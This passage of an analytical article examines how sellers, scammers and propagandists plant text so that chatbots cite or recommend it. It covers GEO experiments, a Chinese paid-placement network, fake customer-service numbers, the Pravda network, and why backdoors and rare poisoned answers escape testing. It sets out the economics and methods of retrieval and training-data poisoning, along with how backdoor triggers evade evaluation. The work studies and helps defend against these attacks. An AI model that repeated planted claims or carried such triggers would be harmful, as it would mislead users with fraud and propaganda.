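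Search companies countered most of these tricks. Google's Florida update of 2003 targeted keyword stuffing, and its Panda update of 2011 made link farms much less useful. A tag called "nofollow" let site owners stop links in comments from helping anyone's ranking. Google also penalized well-known companies. In 2006 it removed BMW's German website from its results for using doorway pages, which exist to rank for a search term and then send visitors somewhere else.

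The business could still be very profitable. *Search + Seizure* (Wang, Der and colleagues, 2014) tracked sellers of counterfeit luxury goods through Google's results for eight months. When the researchers typed "cheap louis vuitton" into Google, seven of the ten results led to shops selling fakes. Across 16 brands, they found 2.8 million such results, 27,008 doorway pages and 7,484 shops, and identified 52 separate campaigns.

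A counterfeit of a $2,400 handbag sold for $250 and cost as little as $20 to make. A new domain cost a few dollars and could rank well within 24 hours. Seizing it through the courts cost 50 to 100 times as much, and the brand's lawyers might wait weeks for a judge. The margin on one handbag could pay for dozens of domains, so a campaign could lose most of its pages and still make money.

*AI Poisoning*, in the trade magazine Search Engine Journal, argues that black-hat SEO declined because Google's penalties left little chance of a lasting benefit. It predicts that AI will revive the practice.

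### What carries over to chatbots

Black-hat operators already control many sites and accounts, although the links between them now matter less. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEOHunter*, point out that an operator only has to get an article into the pages a chatbot retrieves, and can do so by posting on platforms that search engines already treat as reliable. The accounts don't need readers. In the Chinese network that Tang and colleagues studied, the median account on one platform had nine followers.

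Text has also become cheaper to produce. Content farms used to pay people to write filler, and Communications of the ACM carried an early warning that language models could industrialise the work. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) adds that the models could imitate users' clicks on search results, a signal that search engines depend on.

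Tolerance for failure is perhaps the most useful trait that search manipulators bring to targeting chatbots. Someone who expects to lose most of their pages to Google's penalties won't be put off by learning that most planted comments never reach a model.

### Expected gain

Whether planting text is worth the trouble depends on five things:

expected gain = P(used) × V − C − P(caught) × L

P(used) is the chance that the planted text changes an answer, and V is what the changed answer is worth to the manipulator. C is the cost of planting the text, P(caught) is the chance that a search or chatbot company catches the manipulator, and L is what the manipulator loses if caught.

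Retrieval poisoning does well on most of these. Germain needed only one article, and it worked within a day. P(used) is lower for a product with real competitors, and spending more may not raise it much. Tang and colleagues found no relation between how much a client of the Chinese network published and how often chatbots named it. But a failed page costs little, and the seller can try again next week.

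The seller can also show the client a result. Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), an investigation of the Chinese GEO trade, describes the usual procedure. The seller asks the chatbot a question, and the answer doesn't mention the brand. The seller then publishes its articles and asks again. If the brand now appears with the wording the client wanted, that counts as basic delivery.

A chatbot answer that names the client is weaker proof of a GEO firm's success than it looks. Wen and colleagues reworded 30 questions and put both versions to seven OpenAI and Gemini models. Small changes in wording led the models to cite different sites, and with the Gemini models this happened for every question. A seller who tries enough wordings may find one that names the client by luck. Sellers also track whether the brand appears across several phrasings, a result that is harder to get by luck.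 Either way, the firm gets paid if the client is satisfied, whether or not anyone buys a purifier.

Poisoning pretraining data looks like a much worse option for a business. To match the smallest amount of poisoned data in Graf and colleagues' brand test, a seller would need nearly 9,000 comments in the final training data of a model far smaller than ChatGPT. At the survival rates they measured, about 4% of comments posted on pages that accept them would end up in that data, so the seller would have to post nearly 230,000. Fine-tuning then removed most of the effect in the experiment.

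The seller would also have to wait for a new model. The newest web pages in Olmo 3's corpus date from December 2024, and the model came out in 2025. If the new model recommended the purifier, the seller could not prove that the planted comments were responsible, because nobody has a copy of the model trained without them. With retrieval, the seller can take the page down and see whether the recommendation goes away. Someone who submits ratings to a chatbot has the same problem as with pretraining, because they never learn whether the company used the ratings.

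Poisoning pretraining data does have some advantages for a manipulator. The changed model could affect answers for as long as it stays in service, including answers given without a search, and no citation would lead back to whoever planted the text. That might suit a propagandist who can wait for results and has no clients to satisfy.

On softwarecrisis.dev, Bjarnason wrote that for people who already mass-produce spam blogs, the incentives to poison a model "should be irresistible". He was referring to training, but his argument fits retrieval better. Spammers paid to move a page up a few places in search rankings are used to quick results that clients can check, and retrieval offers something similar. The incentive to poison pretraining data looks fairly weak, at least for anyone who has to show a return.

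A page planted for a chatbot to find today may also be collected by a web crawler next month and used to train a model next year. Lian Yunbo, of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, described the result to Beijing Youth Daily as "synthetic consensus", in which later models retrieve, cite and train on mass-produced promotional text until a claim copied from one source seems to come from many. The seller pays nothing extra for the chance, however small, that the text will affect a later model. Sellers could therefore poison training data without planning to.

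### One answer instead of ten links

On a page of search results, a shopper can see ten links and usually tell which ones are advertisements. A chatbot selects among the sources before the shopper sees anything. Wen and colleagues point out that this makes small changes matter more. A page that had no influence on the answer may shape it after moving up just enough to be retrieved. If many people use the same chatbot, the page may affect all their answers at once.

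Shoppers are also less likely to check the sources behind an AI answer. BGR's *You Can Easily Trick AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT And Gemini* cites a Pew Research Center finding that people were about half as likely to click a link in Google's AI summaries as one in ordinary search results. This changes who profits from manipulation. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) notes that synthesised answers let users bypass other websites, which then lose advertising revenue. A purifier brand can benefit from a mention without the visits that an ad-funded spam blog needs, because the shopper may buy the purifier anywhere.

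Visits from chatbots may be valuable when they do happen. BGR also cites the analytics firm Similarweb, which counted more than 230 million referrals a month in 2025, four times the earlier level, and found these visitors more likely to buy. A Salesforce survey cited by Wen and colleagues found that 39% of 8,350 shoppers in 21 countries used AI for tasks such as finding products.

### The original GEO experiment

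Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023), in *GEO*, introduced the term generative engine optimisation and made the first large attempt to measure it. Their main measure of a page's success was the share of the answer's words in sentences that cite the page, with sentences near the top counting for more. They needed a new measure because a written answer doesn't rank the pages it cites. The scores of all the pages cited in an answer add up to 100.

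The researchers collected 10,000 questions and used 1,000 of them to compare nine ways of rewriting a web page. For each question, they took the top five Google results, had a language model rewrite one page chosen at random, and asked GPT-3.5 to answer from all five.

An unedited page scored 19.3 on average, close to the 20 that five equal pages would each get. Adding quotations from relevant sources raised the score to 27.2, a gain of 41%. Adding statistics raised it to 25.2, and just making the text more fluent raised it to 24.7. Keyword stuffing, an old search-engine trick, lowered it to 17.7. On Perplexity, a commercial service, quotations raised the score from 24.1 to 29.1. Statistics raised a second measure there, a language model's rating of each citation's prominence and influence, by 37%.

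The scores are shares of a fixed total, so one page can gain only if others lose. When Aggarwal and colleagues rewrote all five pages to cite more sources, the page that Google had ranked fifth gained 115% in visibility and the top page lost 30%. They see this as good for small websites that can't compete on links, but it helps a spammer with a mediocre page just as much.

Every page in the main experiment had already reached Google's top five, which is the difficult part for most sellers. Aggarwal and colleagues also measured how much of an answer cited a page, not whether the answer recommended a product or whether anybody bought it.

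Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, tested recommendations more directly, with newer chatbots. They invented 80 brands and put six versions of each brand's product on live web pages. The versions had the same specifications and almost the same price, but different descriptions and reviews. One was unedited, and the other five each came from a different GEO method. The most successful method, CORE, revises text in response to the rankings that models give it. Its version ranked first for 76% of brands on ChatGPT, 68% on Grok and 66% on Gemini, compared with the 17% expected by chance.

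That is a large effect for wording alone, but the researchers had tuned CORE partly on ChatGPT's rankings and supplied the page addresses, so the chatbots didn't have to find the pages. The results were also less dependable than the averages suggest. Any two of the chatbots agreed on the best product for only 49–66% of brands. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 received the same text directly, it ranked CORE's versions last on average. A seller who wants a recommendation from every chatbot may have to write a separate version for each.

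### The market for GEO

GEO is now a business with outside investors. Wen and colleagues point to firms such as Profound and AirOps, and cite AirOps's $40 million funding round at a $225 million valuation. These firms repeatedly ask chatbots questions a client's customers might ask, record which brands and pages appear, and adjust the client's content accordingly. Much of that content goes on outside sites such as Reddit, whereas most academic experiments change only the client's own pages.

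Total sales and typical prices are harder to establish. Funding rounds reflect investors' hopes, and BGR calls the trade a "cottage industry" without giving a figure. BGR lists sellers of cannabis gummies, hair transplants and gold investments among those who appear in manipulated answers.

Beijing Youth Daily found similar customers in China. Many are small or new brands that can't afford advertising on big platforms and that a chatbot would be unlikely to mention on its own. Health products, cosmetics and specialised appliances are common because their margins are high and their industry standards are immature. An employee of one GEO firm said the firm pays for placements on news sites because models give those sites more weight, and uses ordinary publishing accounts to publish in bulk and to run articles that news sites would reject.

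### Whether honesty pays as well

The expected-gain formula applies whether or not the text is true. Several of the methods that worked for Aggarwal and colleagues, such as improving fluency or citing sources, are ones a good editor would recommend, but others encourage fabrication. Kong and colleagues ran the rewritten product descriptions through an automated check for numbers that the specifications contradicted or did not support. It flagged all 80 descriptions that a model had rewritten to include more statistics, but only six of the 320 produced by the other four methods. The winning method was among those four, so in that test a product could come first without invented figures. The check did not cover other kinds of false claim.

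Chatbot companies could further reduce the incentive to manipulate. *Mechanism Design for Generative Engines* (2026) simulates a repeated game between a platform and the people who write for it. When the platform rewarded factual content supported by sources and penalised suspicious manipulation, writers made more substantive edits, answers improved, and writers lost almost no exposure. Real writers may be more inventive than simulated ones, and the scheme works only if the platform can recognise manipulation.

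Nestaas and colleagues observe that a page that closely matches a shopper's question can persuade a model even when the page's claims are false. Traditional SEO treats matching a page to likely searches as good practice. Penalising only the dishonest pages is not always easy, because a company would have to work out which claims are true.

Penalties also hurt some manipulators more than others. Google's spam policies now cover manipulation of its AI answers, and an established manufacturer such as BMW has a website and a reputation to lose. A seller working through throwaway accounts loses only the accounts. Public exposure can even bring in business. Months after a television exposé in March 2026, Beijing Youth Daily found that the Chinese trade had survived and that more people knew about it. Sellers now offered "source management" instead of influence over a model's answers. If someone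 complains, the brand can blame the agency, the agency can call its work content optimisation, and the platform can say it only collected what was already public.

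## Documented attempts to manipulate chatbot answers

In March 2026, China Central Television's annual consumer-rights broadcast exposed China's GEO trade. According to Beijing Youth Daily, a company entered a fictitious smart wristband into a GEO system, which wrote several promotional articles and published them online. Some chatbots then listed the wristband when asked which health wristband to buy. Tang and colleagues note that this took only days.

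Only the planted articles described the wristband, so the recommendations must have come from them. Unlike Germain's hot-dog ranking, the wristband also had many real competitors. Planted pages can therefore get a product into an answer even in a crowded market, but a television demonstration can't show how often they fail.

Beijing Youth Daily also reports a case involving a real product. A little-known brand of baijiu, a Chinese spirit, used small websites to publish baseless claims that it had outscored the famous brands Moutai and Wuliangye. Several chatbots then put it among the top ten. This is weaker evidence than the wristband case, because a real brand could have made the list for other reasons.

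### A network of 1,985 accounts

Earlier audits recorded which pages chatbots cited but could not determine who had produced them. In research from November 2026, Tang and colleagues started instead with the people who sell the articles.

They paid a commercial GEO vendor for two articles promoting a fictitious company, then started from the accounts that published them. They collected the names of other clients from each account's history, searched for those names on the Chinese platforms Bilibili, Baijiahao and 360kuai, and examined the accounts that turned up. They counted an active account as part of the network if it promoted several clients, reused another account's titles for the same client, or posted about a client within a day of at least two other accounts.

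This produced 3,755 accounts. The researchers set aside genuine news outlets and collected the 732,627 articles published by 1,985 of the accounts. They classified 466,357 of those articles as paid placements.

The researchers inferred that the placements were paid, except for the two articles they had bought themselves. Only 11% of the placements name a known client in the title. The researchers identified the rest from the wording of the titles, with a text classifier, or from the account's history. A human checker agreed with the labels on 89% of 153 articles, but the paper's agreement statistic implies that chance alone would have produced about 77% agreement.

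The test for accounts has a similar weakness. In a sample of 72 accounts, it accepted 60 of the 65 that a human checker assigned to the network, but also five of the seven ordinary ones. Seven is too few to estimate an error rate, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge, though some of the 1,985 accounts probably don't belong to the network. But the search also seems to have missed about a third of the accounts it could have found on Bilibili, so the whole network may well be larger.

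The evidence of coordination is much stronger. The researchers found 363 pairs of accounts on different platforms that repeatedly published articles under the same titles. The second article typically appeared 32 minutes after the first, compared with a typical gap of 282 days when dates were drawn at random from the same client's articles.

Nearly all of the clients sell ordinary things such as bicycles, cat food and skincare, whereas earlier studies of Chinese search spam had found mostly gambling, counterfeits and other illicit trade. The network also promotes liver pills, private hospitals and stock tips, where a bad recommendation could do harm. Its main format is a ranked list that answers a shopper's question and puts the client at the top. On the main group of Bilibili accounts, such recommendation articles grew from 16% of placements in 2024 to 57% in 2025, as Chinese chatbots were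 starting to search the web.

Many of the accounts have names that suggest a news outlet or an expert, so their unlabelled advertisements deceive readers even when the claims about the product are true.

### How often chatbots cited the network

Tang and colleagues then asked nine AI assistants nine questions of the kind the articles were written to answer, usually three times each. Their estimate of the network's share of the 1,580 distinct pages cited depends on what counts as a match:

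- Network accounts had written 4.5% of the pages.
- Copies of network articles on other sites, and pages with a network account in the byline, bring the share to 7.2%.
- Every other page that names the client brings it to 20%.

The 20% includes honest coverage of the clients, so it is an upper limit. The 4.5% excludes copies on sites the researchers did not search, but it includes a few pages by genuine news outlets. Without those pages, it falls to 3.9%. None of these figures applies to chatbots' citations in general, because every question was about a subject the network had targeted.

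A second test measured recommendations. The researchers chose 14 clients with long-running campaigns, asked one question about each client's product category, and compared how often the answers named the client and the category's leading brand. The table combines both tests, though Metaso did not complete the second.

| Assistant | Cited pages by network accounts | Including copies and bylines | Including any page naming the client | Answers naming the client | Answers naming the leading brand |
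|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wenxin (Baidu) | 18% | 22% | 38% | 46% | 76% |
| Metaso | 5% | 8% | 25% | – | – |
| Gemini | 2% | 4% | 18% | 64% | 79% |
| ChatGPT | 0% | 0% | 16% | 43% | 62% |
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | 0% | 2% | 15% | 38% | 67% |
| 360 AI Search | 1% | 7% | 15% | 74% | 64% |
| Google AI Mode | 0% | 5% | 13% | 57% | 62% |
| Google AI Overviews | 2% | 3% | 13% | 59% | 71% |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 2% | 5% | 36% | 64% |

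Wenxin made about four fifths of the citations to pages published by the network's accounts. Baidu runs both Wenxin and Baijiahao, the platform that supplied 27% of Wenxin's citations in the first test. DeepSeek cited the network least. An official of the China Advertising Association told Beijing Youth Daily that DeepSeek treats self-publishing accounts without a news licence as high-risk sources, which may be the reason.

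The researchers could not trace any page that ChatGPT cited to the network by its author, byline or title. The 16% figure for ChatGPT consists entirely of pages that mention a client, and some of those may be genuine reviews. The researchers also used 2024 versions of GPT-4o through a programming interface, so the result is weak evidence about the ChatGPT that people were using in late 2026.

### Whether the articles worked

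Tang and colleagues say their work "demonstrates the effectiveness" of such placements at influencing chatbots' answers. In the second test, the assistants named the client in 52% of the 334 usable answers and the leading brand in 68%.

Comparing the clients with the leading brand doesn't show whether the articles worked, although 52% looks impressive for obscure brands. Judging that would require knowing how often the assistants would have named the client without the articles. Some clients also get genuine press coverage. The paper says that the naming rate measures an association and not the effect of any placement, which is more cautious than its abstract.

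Even the gap between clients and leading brands is uncertain. Answers to the same question tend to agree, so 334 answers to 14 questions contain much less information than 334 independent answers would. With this taken into account, the clients could be anywhere from 37 percentage points behind the leaders to 7 points ahead.

In five categories, including exam preparation, at least 79% of answers named the client, but in four others, including cat food and air conditioners, at most 17% did.

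The clients who published the most articles did not do best, though one might expect them to if the articles drove the recommendations. The researchers checked this again with 40 other clients, divided into four groups by number of articles. The assistants named the client in 11 of 30 answers for the group with the fewest articles, 11 of 29 and 5 of 30 for the next two groups, and 13 of 30 for the group with the most. These results could mean that the articles make little difference, or that a few well-placed ones are enough and the rest are wasted. The second explanation would make sense when a chatbot reads only a handful of pages.

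The sources cited in individual answers provide somewhat better evidence. In the first test, 59% of answers that cited at least one page naming the client also named the client, compared with 15% of answers that cited no such page. However, a well-known brand would produce the same pattern because it appears more often in both web pages and answers.

The most convincing case involves a client's bicycle brand. Since June 2024, 188 accounts had published 1,185 articles naming the brand, many of them ranking it first in a peculiar hierarchy of bicycle makers. Wenxin repeated the hierarchy in two of its three answers. One of the two cited a network article, and both cited a page on another website that shared a 2,630-character passage with that article. Gemini repeated the claim from a different network article. Google AI Overviews ranked an established rival first and attributed the brand's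 title to commercial promotion.

A claim this odd is unlikely to have reached several chatbots independently, so the campaign probably shaped those answers. Tang and colleagues say they can't tell which page supplied the claim or who copied whom.

The network also advertises GEO vendors. When the researchers asked chatbots which GEO vendors were good, 21 of 25 answers named at least one that the network promotes. Its articles defending clients were less effective. When the researchers asked whether a stock-advice client was reliable, 19 of 25 answers mentioned the firm's regulatory penalty.

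### After the broadcast

On 30 April 2026, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, announced a campaign against the misuse of AI applications. According to Beijing Youth Daily, "AI data poisoning" was one of its main targets, and a bulletin on 2 September explicitly included malicious marketing through GEO in that category. China's advertising law already required advertisements to be recognisable as such, and official guidance from 2024 applies this requirement to unlabelled online promotion.

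These measures have so far dealt with individual vendors and articles, as Tang and colleagues point out, but a single client's campaign can involve nearly 200 accounts. Fu Zhong, a former prosecutor who now advises on legal public relations, told Beijing Youth Daily that there had been few cases. He thinks the law is clear enough, but that officials need to understand law, publicity and online platforms to apply it.

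The number of network accounts publishing each month did not fall after the broadcast, but the articles changed. On the main group of Bilibili accounts, titles that promised a ranking, the programme's main example, fell from 50% of placements in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026. Titles built around a shopper's question rose from 14% to 22%.

The bicycle campaign kept publishing rankings until the end of August, then switched within days to mostly other kinds of articles. These made up 71 of its 80 new articles in early September. Many of them warned readers that rankings or AI answers were misleading, then explained where the client "really" stood.

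The switch coincided with the regulator's September bulletin. Tang and colleagues can't say whether the vendor was avoiding enforcement or the client had asked for something different. When they questioned the chatbots in October, the chatbots were still citing the network despite the broadcast and the regulator's campaign.

### False customer-service numbers

Other manipulators try to take money directly from users. In September 2026 the Israeli security researchers Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz published findings, known as Dark Sourcery, about false telephone numbers for well-known companies. According to Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026), scammers post the numbers where search engines and chatbots will find them. Someone who asks how to cancel a flight then gets a false number and reaches a professional-sounding call centre, which offers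 to help but charges far more than the airline would.

The researchers' detection system found active attacks on 374 brands, mainly airlines, travel platforms and banks. Thousands of new posts appear every day, some of them on government and university websites. Chatbots can keep using archived copies after a site has deleted the original.

Scammers have targeted 374 brands, but this figure does not show how many of those brands chatbots give out false numbers for, or how often. The researchers documented individual cases and sent them to OpenAI, which closed the report as "not reproducible", saying that a model's answers vary between queries. Google told them that misleading AI-generated information was outside the scope of its vulnerability reward programme.

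OpenAI's reason is a poor answer to the complaint, because the scam can still make money if the false number appears only some of the time, even though fewer people will call it.

In June 2026, TechSpot's *PSA* reported a warning from the scam-checking service Ask Silver that it had found fake shopping sites in AI-generated answers. Those sites were also on the open web, so a chatbot could have picked them up even if their owners were only trying to fool search engines.

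### The Pravda network

The best-known political case is the Pravda network, a group of Moscow-based websites that published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. The sites collect their material from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin influencers and others, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), and produce none of their own. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project warned of a risk of "LLM grooming", saying the network seemed to be aimed more at chatbots than at people.

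The following month NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), an audit of how ten leading chatbots responded to false claims that the network had spread. According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, the chatbots repeated the claim in 33.5% of cases, identified it as disinformation in 48.2%, and gave no clear answer in 18.2%.

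Sadeghi and Blachez describe the network as infiltrating the data that chatbots retrieve. They quote John Mark Dougan, an American working in Moscow, as a sign that propagandists intended this. He told a conference of Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". His remark shows that he hoped to do this, but not that anyone had succeeded.

On a single day in April 2025, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues put 13 questions about claims from the Pravda network to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, repeating each one from Manchester and Bern. They reported the results in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), a reply in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%), nearly all from Copilot, referred to a Pravda site, and only four of these used the site to support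 a false claim.

The two studies used different questions, chatbots and rules for classifying answers, so it is hard to say why one found 33% and the other 5%. Alyukov and colleagues say that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of questions or its classification rules, and that it used obscure questions designed to get past safety filters. They also say it grouped claims that chatbots repeated with claims that chatbots flagged as false. The published breakdown does list the debunked claims separately, so this last criticism may concern how NewsGuard classified particular answers, which nobody can check without the rules.

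There is also disagreement about why chatbots refer to Pravda sites. Alyukov and colleagues attribute it to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little. Three of their questions concerned broad claims that the press had widely debunked, and none of the 96 answers referred to a Pravda site. The other ten concerned narrow details that closely matched Pravda stories, and 34 of the 320 answers (about 11%) referred to a Pravda site. If the network had successfully groomed the models, they argue, the models should have referred to it across all kinds of questions.

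That argument counts against the idea that the network had changed the models in general, but much less against retrieval poisoning, which should work best where the planted page has few competitors. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be targeting data voids on purpose. Ridl argues that the reply does not contradict NewsGuard's broader finding, since propaganda does well where reliable information is scarce. Alyukov and colleagues themselves accept that someone can create a void artificially.

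So the two explanations are compatible. A data void explains why a chatbot uses a poor source, and the network explains why that source contains a false story. The reply is more persuasive about how much this matters to ordinary users, who seldom ask about obscure details that only a propaganda site has covered. It was a small study, though, and was presented as preliminary.

Both studies tested chatbots' answers, and neither could show whether the network had affected training. Its pages are available for training, since DFRLab found many of them in Common Crawl. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how the makers of a multilingual model removed the network's domains, along with others under EU sanctions, from its training data. They believed that nobody had filtered propaganda this way before. Their precaution shows that they took the risk seriously, but not that the network had influenced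 any other model.

Israel's government, like Russia's, has been linked to such an effort. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* recounts an August 2026 Guardian report about a fake American think tank with Israeli funding, whose website published a hundred reports in nine days to prime chatbots with pro-Israel arguments. According to Nick Cleveland-Stout of the Quincy Institute, the Israeli government paid an advertising firm nearly a million dollars for the work through subcontractors. The volume and the money suggest a deliberate campaign, but the account includes no test of whether any chatbot's answers changed.

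### Protest against AI crawlers

Some people plant false text to damage AI systems. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes a growing online movement in August 2026 that hopes to poison future models' training data with enough misleading material to make them less useful, which is an ambitious goal.

The movement's best-documented success involved retrieval. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) reports on a Reddit group that had attracted 46,000 followers since January. Its members posted false claims that Donald Trump had died of rabies, and for a while the search engine DuckDuckGo's AI summary repeated them, giving the date of death as 7 June 2026. The summary appears to have been corrected since.

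This absurd story beat the constant news coverage of a sitting president, possibly because reporters rarely publish articles confirming that somebody is still alive. A search about a president's death might therefore find the hoax more easily than evidence against it.

AdNews quotes Robbie Ford of Monash University, who considers the group's attacks fairly effective and compares them with what brands call AI optimisation. One incident is weak evidence of effectiveness, and it involved a search summary that was easy to correct. Reddit has left the group alone because it regards the posts as obvious satire.

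Nobody has shown that the movement has made a commercial model worse. One page from the Nepenthes crawler trap got into the FineWeb corpus, but damaging a model's overall performance requires more planted text as corpora grow.

### Retrieval or training

| Case | Who acted | Evidence of an effect on answers | Likely route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented wristband | A company using a GEO system | Some chatbots recommended a product that did not exist | Retrieval |
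| Chinese GEO network | Vendors working for paying clients | Chatbots cited its articles and repeated at least one odd claim; overall effect unknown | Retrieval |
| False support numbers | Scammers | Documented examples, without a success rate | Retrieval |
| Pravda network | Moscow-based propagandists | Some chatbots cited it, mostly on obscure subjects; frequency disputed | Retrieval |
| Fake think tank | An advertising firm paid by the Israeli government | None measured | Unknown |
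| False report of Trump's death | Members of a Reddit group | One search summary repeated it for a time | Retrieval |

The wristband is the clearest case of successful retrieval poisoning. A commercial developer is very unlikely to have collected the articles, trained a new model on them and released it within a few days. The DuckDuckGo summary also changed too quickly for training to be a likely explanation. For the GEO network and the Pravda sites, the citations show that the planted pages reached the chatbots, but their influence on the answers is uncertain.

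None of these cases shows that anyone poisoned a commercial model's training data. The closest candidate comes from the study by Alyukov and colleagues, in which 17 of the 21 answers that supported a false Kremlin claim did not rely on a link to a Pravda site. The models may have learned some of those claims in training, or the chatbots may have retrieved them from other pages. Even claims learned in training need not have come from the Pravda network, which copies stories already published by Russian state media and their supporters.

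## Why an outsider can rarely tell that a model was poisoned

Alyukov and colleagues found 17 answers that supported a false claim without relying on a Pravda link, but they could not tell where the chatbots had got the claim. Anyone who suspects poisoning has the same problem. They have to establish separately whether an answer is wrong or slanted, whether planted text made it so, and whether somebody planted the text on purpose. Evidence that settles one of these questions may not help with the others.

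### Wrong, caused and deliberate

A tester can find out whether an answer is wrong by checking it against the world. If ChatGPT says that an air purifier makes 20 decibels of noise, the tester can measure the noise with a sound meter. The tester should ask more than once, because chatbots' answers vary. Alyukov and colleagues repeated every question four times in each city. Repeated answers from ChatGPT, Copilot and Grok disagreed about the false claim only 3–4% of the time, compared with 17% for Gemini.

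To find out whether planted text caused a chatbot's answer, a tester needs to know what the same chatbot would have written without it. This can be easy if the chatbot retrieved the text from a web page, because the page's owner can take it down and someone can ask again. If the text was in the training data, the tester needs a second model trained on the same data without it. Finding the text in the training data doesn't prove that it caused the answer, because the model may have learned the claim from another page.

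A model learns the same thing from a sincere but mistaken review as from a paid one with identical wording, so its answers can't show whether anyone meant to manipulate it. To establish intent, investigators need to find payments, coordinated accounts or an admission. Even an admission, such as John Mark Dougan's, isn't evidence that the manipulation worked. A bad answer may also have no intent behind it, as when Google's AI Overviews praised purifiers that didn't exist.

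### How rare behaviour escapes testing

Suppose a poisoned chatbot gives the planted answer to a fraction f of the questions people ask. One random test question misses it with probability 1 − f, and n independent questions all miss it with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. So

P(found) = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

When f is small, (1 − f)ⁿ is close to e^(−fn), which drops to 5% when fn is about 3. A tester therefore needs about 3/f questions to have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once.

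Suppose the chatbot recommends a worthless purifier in one of every 10,000 answers. A tester who asks 1,000 questions has about a 9.5% chance of seeing that recommendation at least once (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰), and would need to ask about 30,000 to have a 95% chance. If the chatbot answers a million questions a day, about 100 people a day will get the bad recommendation.

| Share of questions affected | Chance that 1,000 random questions find it | Questions needed for a 95% chance |
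|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | more than 99.9% | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | 3 million |

These figures assume that the test questions resemble real ones and that somebody recognises the bad answer among 30,000 others. A tester who already suspects a particular subject needs far fewer questions. If the chatbot recommends the worthless purifier whenever anyone asks about purifiers, one such question will produce the recommendation.

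A backdoor removes that advantage, because the subject of the question doesn't matter unless the question contains the trigger. A trigger of six random letters is one of about 309 million possibilities (26⁶), so by the same rule a tester guessing blindly would need more than 900 million attempts. Near misses don't help either, since the models that Souly and colleagues poisoned behaved normally without the exact trigger. The researchers warn that typical evaluations can therefore miss a backdoor.

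A tester who knows the trigger may still miss the poisoning. When the trigger was a rare string, Hu and colleagues' largest poisoned agent issued the malicious command on only 1.8% of single attempts. At that rate, a tester would need about 170 attempts with the exact string to be 95% sure of seeing the command.

### Nobody can look up the best purifier

A tester can prove a noise figure wrong, but can't do the same for "brand X makes the best air purifier", because reviewers weigh noise, price and the cost of filters differently. A model may also give a brand exactly the same recommendation whether thousands of satisfied customers praised it online or its seller wrote the praise while posing as them.

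Bayes' rule, which says how far a piece of evidence should change a belief, shows how little a favourable answer proves. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Take 1,000 products, each with one question that might lead a chatbot to recommend it. Sellers have poisoned the chatbot in favour of 20 of them, and it recommends 90% of those, or 18. It also recommends 30% of the other 980, or 294, for ordinary reasons such as popularity. Then

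P(poisoned, given recommended) = 18 ÷ (18 + 294) ≈ 5.8%

The recommendation raises the probability of poisoning from 2% to 5.8%, so about 94% of the recommended products involve no poisoning. This example assumes that poisoning nearly always works, but in the largest fine-tuned model that Graf and colleagues tested, a brand preference planted in pretraining shifted the results by only 2.6 percentage points. If poisoning raised the chance of a recommendation from 30% to 32.6%, a recommendation would raise the probability of poisoning from 2% to about 2.2%.

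Asking a chatbot the same question a hundred times gives a better estimate of how often it recommends a product, but doesn't show whether poisoning is the reason. A chatbot may also recommend a brand every time because the brand is popular.

A strange claim is much better evidence. Suppose the chatbot repeats the seller's peculiar wording for the same 18 poisoned products, but would produce similar wording for only one in 1,000 of the others. Then about 95% of the products with such wording are poisoned. This is why the odd hierarchy of bicycle makers in the Chinese GEO study was more convincing than the many answers that merely named a client. A careful seller can avoid leaving this clue by promoting the product in ordinary words.

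No unpoisoned copy of ChatGPT exists for comparison. Even with one, a tester would need about 5,000 independent answers from each copy to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 32.6% at the usual 5% significance level. An older version differs in many other ways and may have been trained on the same planted text. A rival chatbot may have been too, and rivals' answers often differ anyway, as they did for Kong and colleagues' product descriptions.

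### Searching the data for past attacks

People with access to the training data can look for the attack itself. Carlini and colleagues showed that attackers could poison image datasets by buying lapsed domains, then checked whether anyone already had. They looked for domains that had changed owners since a dataset's release and now served different images.

The researchers had the original pictures for CC3M, a dataset of 3.3 million images. When they compared pictures by appearance, only one domain with more than ten images had both changed pictures and a change in its registration. A speculator had bought it and was answering every image request with an advertisement. An exact comparison flagged two more domains, but their owners had only let the registration lapse for a while and re-encoded the pictures.

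Nobody had saved the original pictures for LAION-400M, so the researchers had to rely on stored fingerprints, lists of numbers that summarise what each picture shows. By August 2022, 4.2 million of the dataset's 5.6 million domains hosted at least one changed image. The researchers examined a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and none appeared malicious.

An exact comparison raises a false alarm whenever a site resizes its pictures, and a comparison by appearance can miss a picture that somebody has carefully altered to keep the same fingerprint.

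The LAION search makes a very large attack unlikely, since the most heavily changed domains were harmless, but it is weaker evidence against small attacks. By the 3/f rule, finding no malicious domains in a random sample of 3,000 would still be compatible with about one in 1,000 being malicious, or some 4,200 of the 4.2 million.

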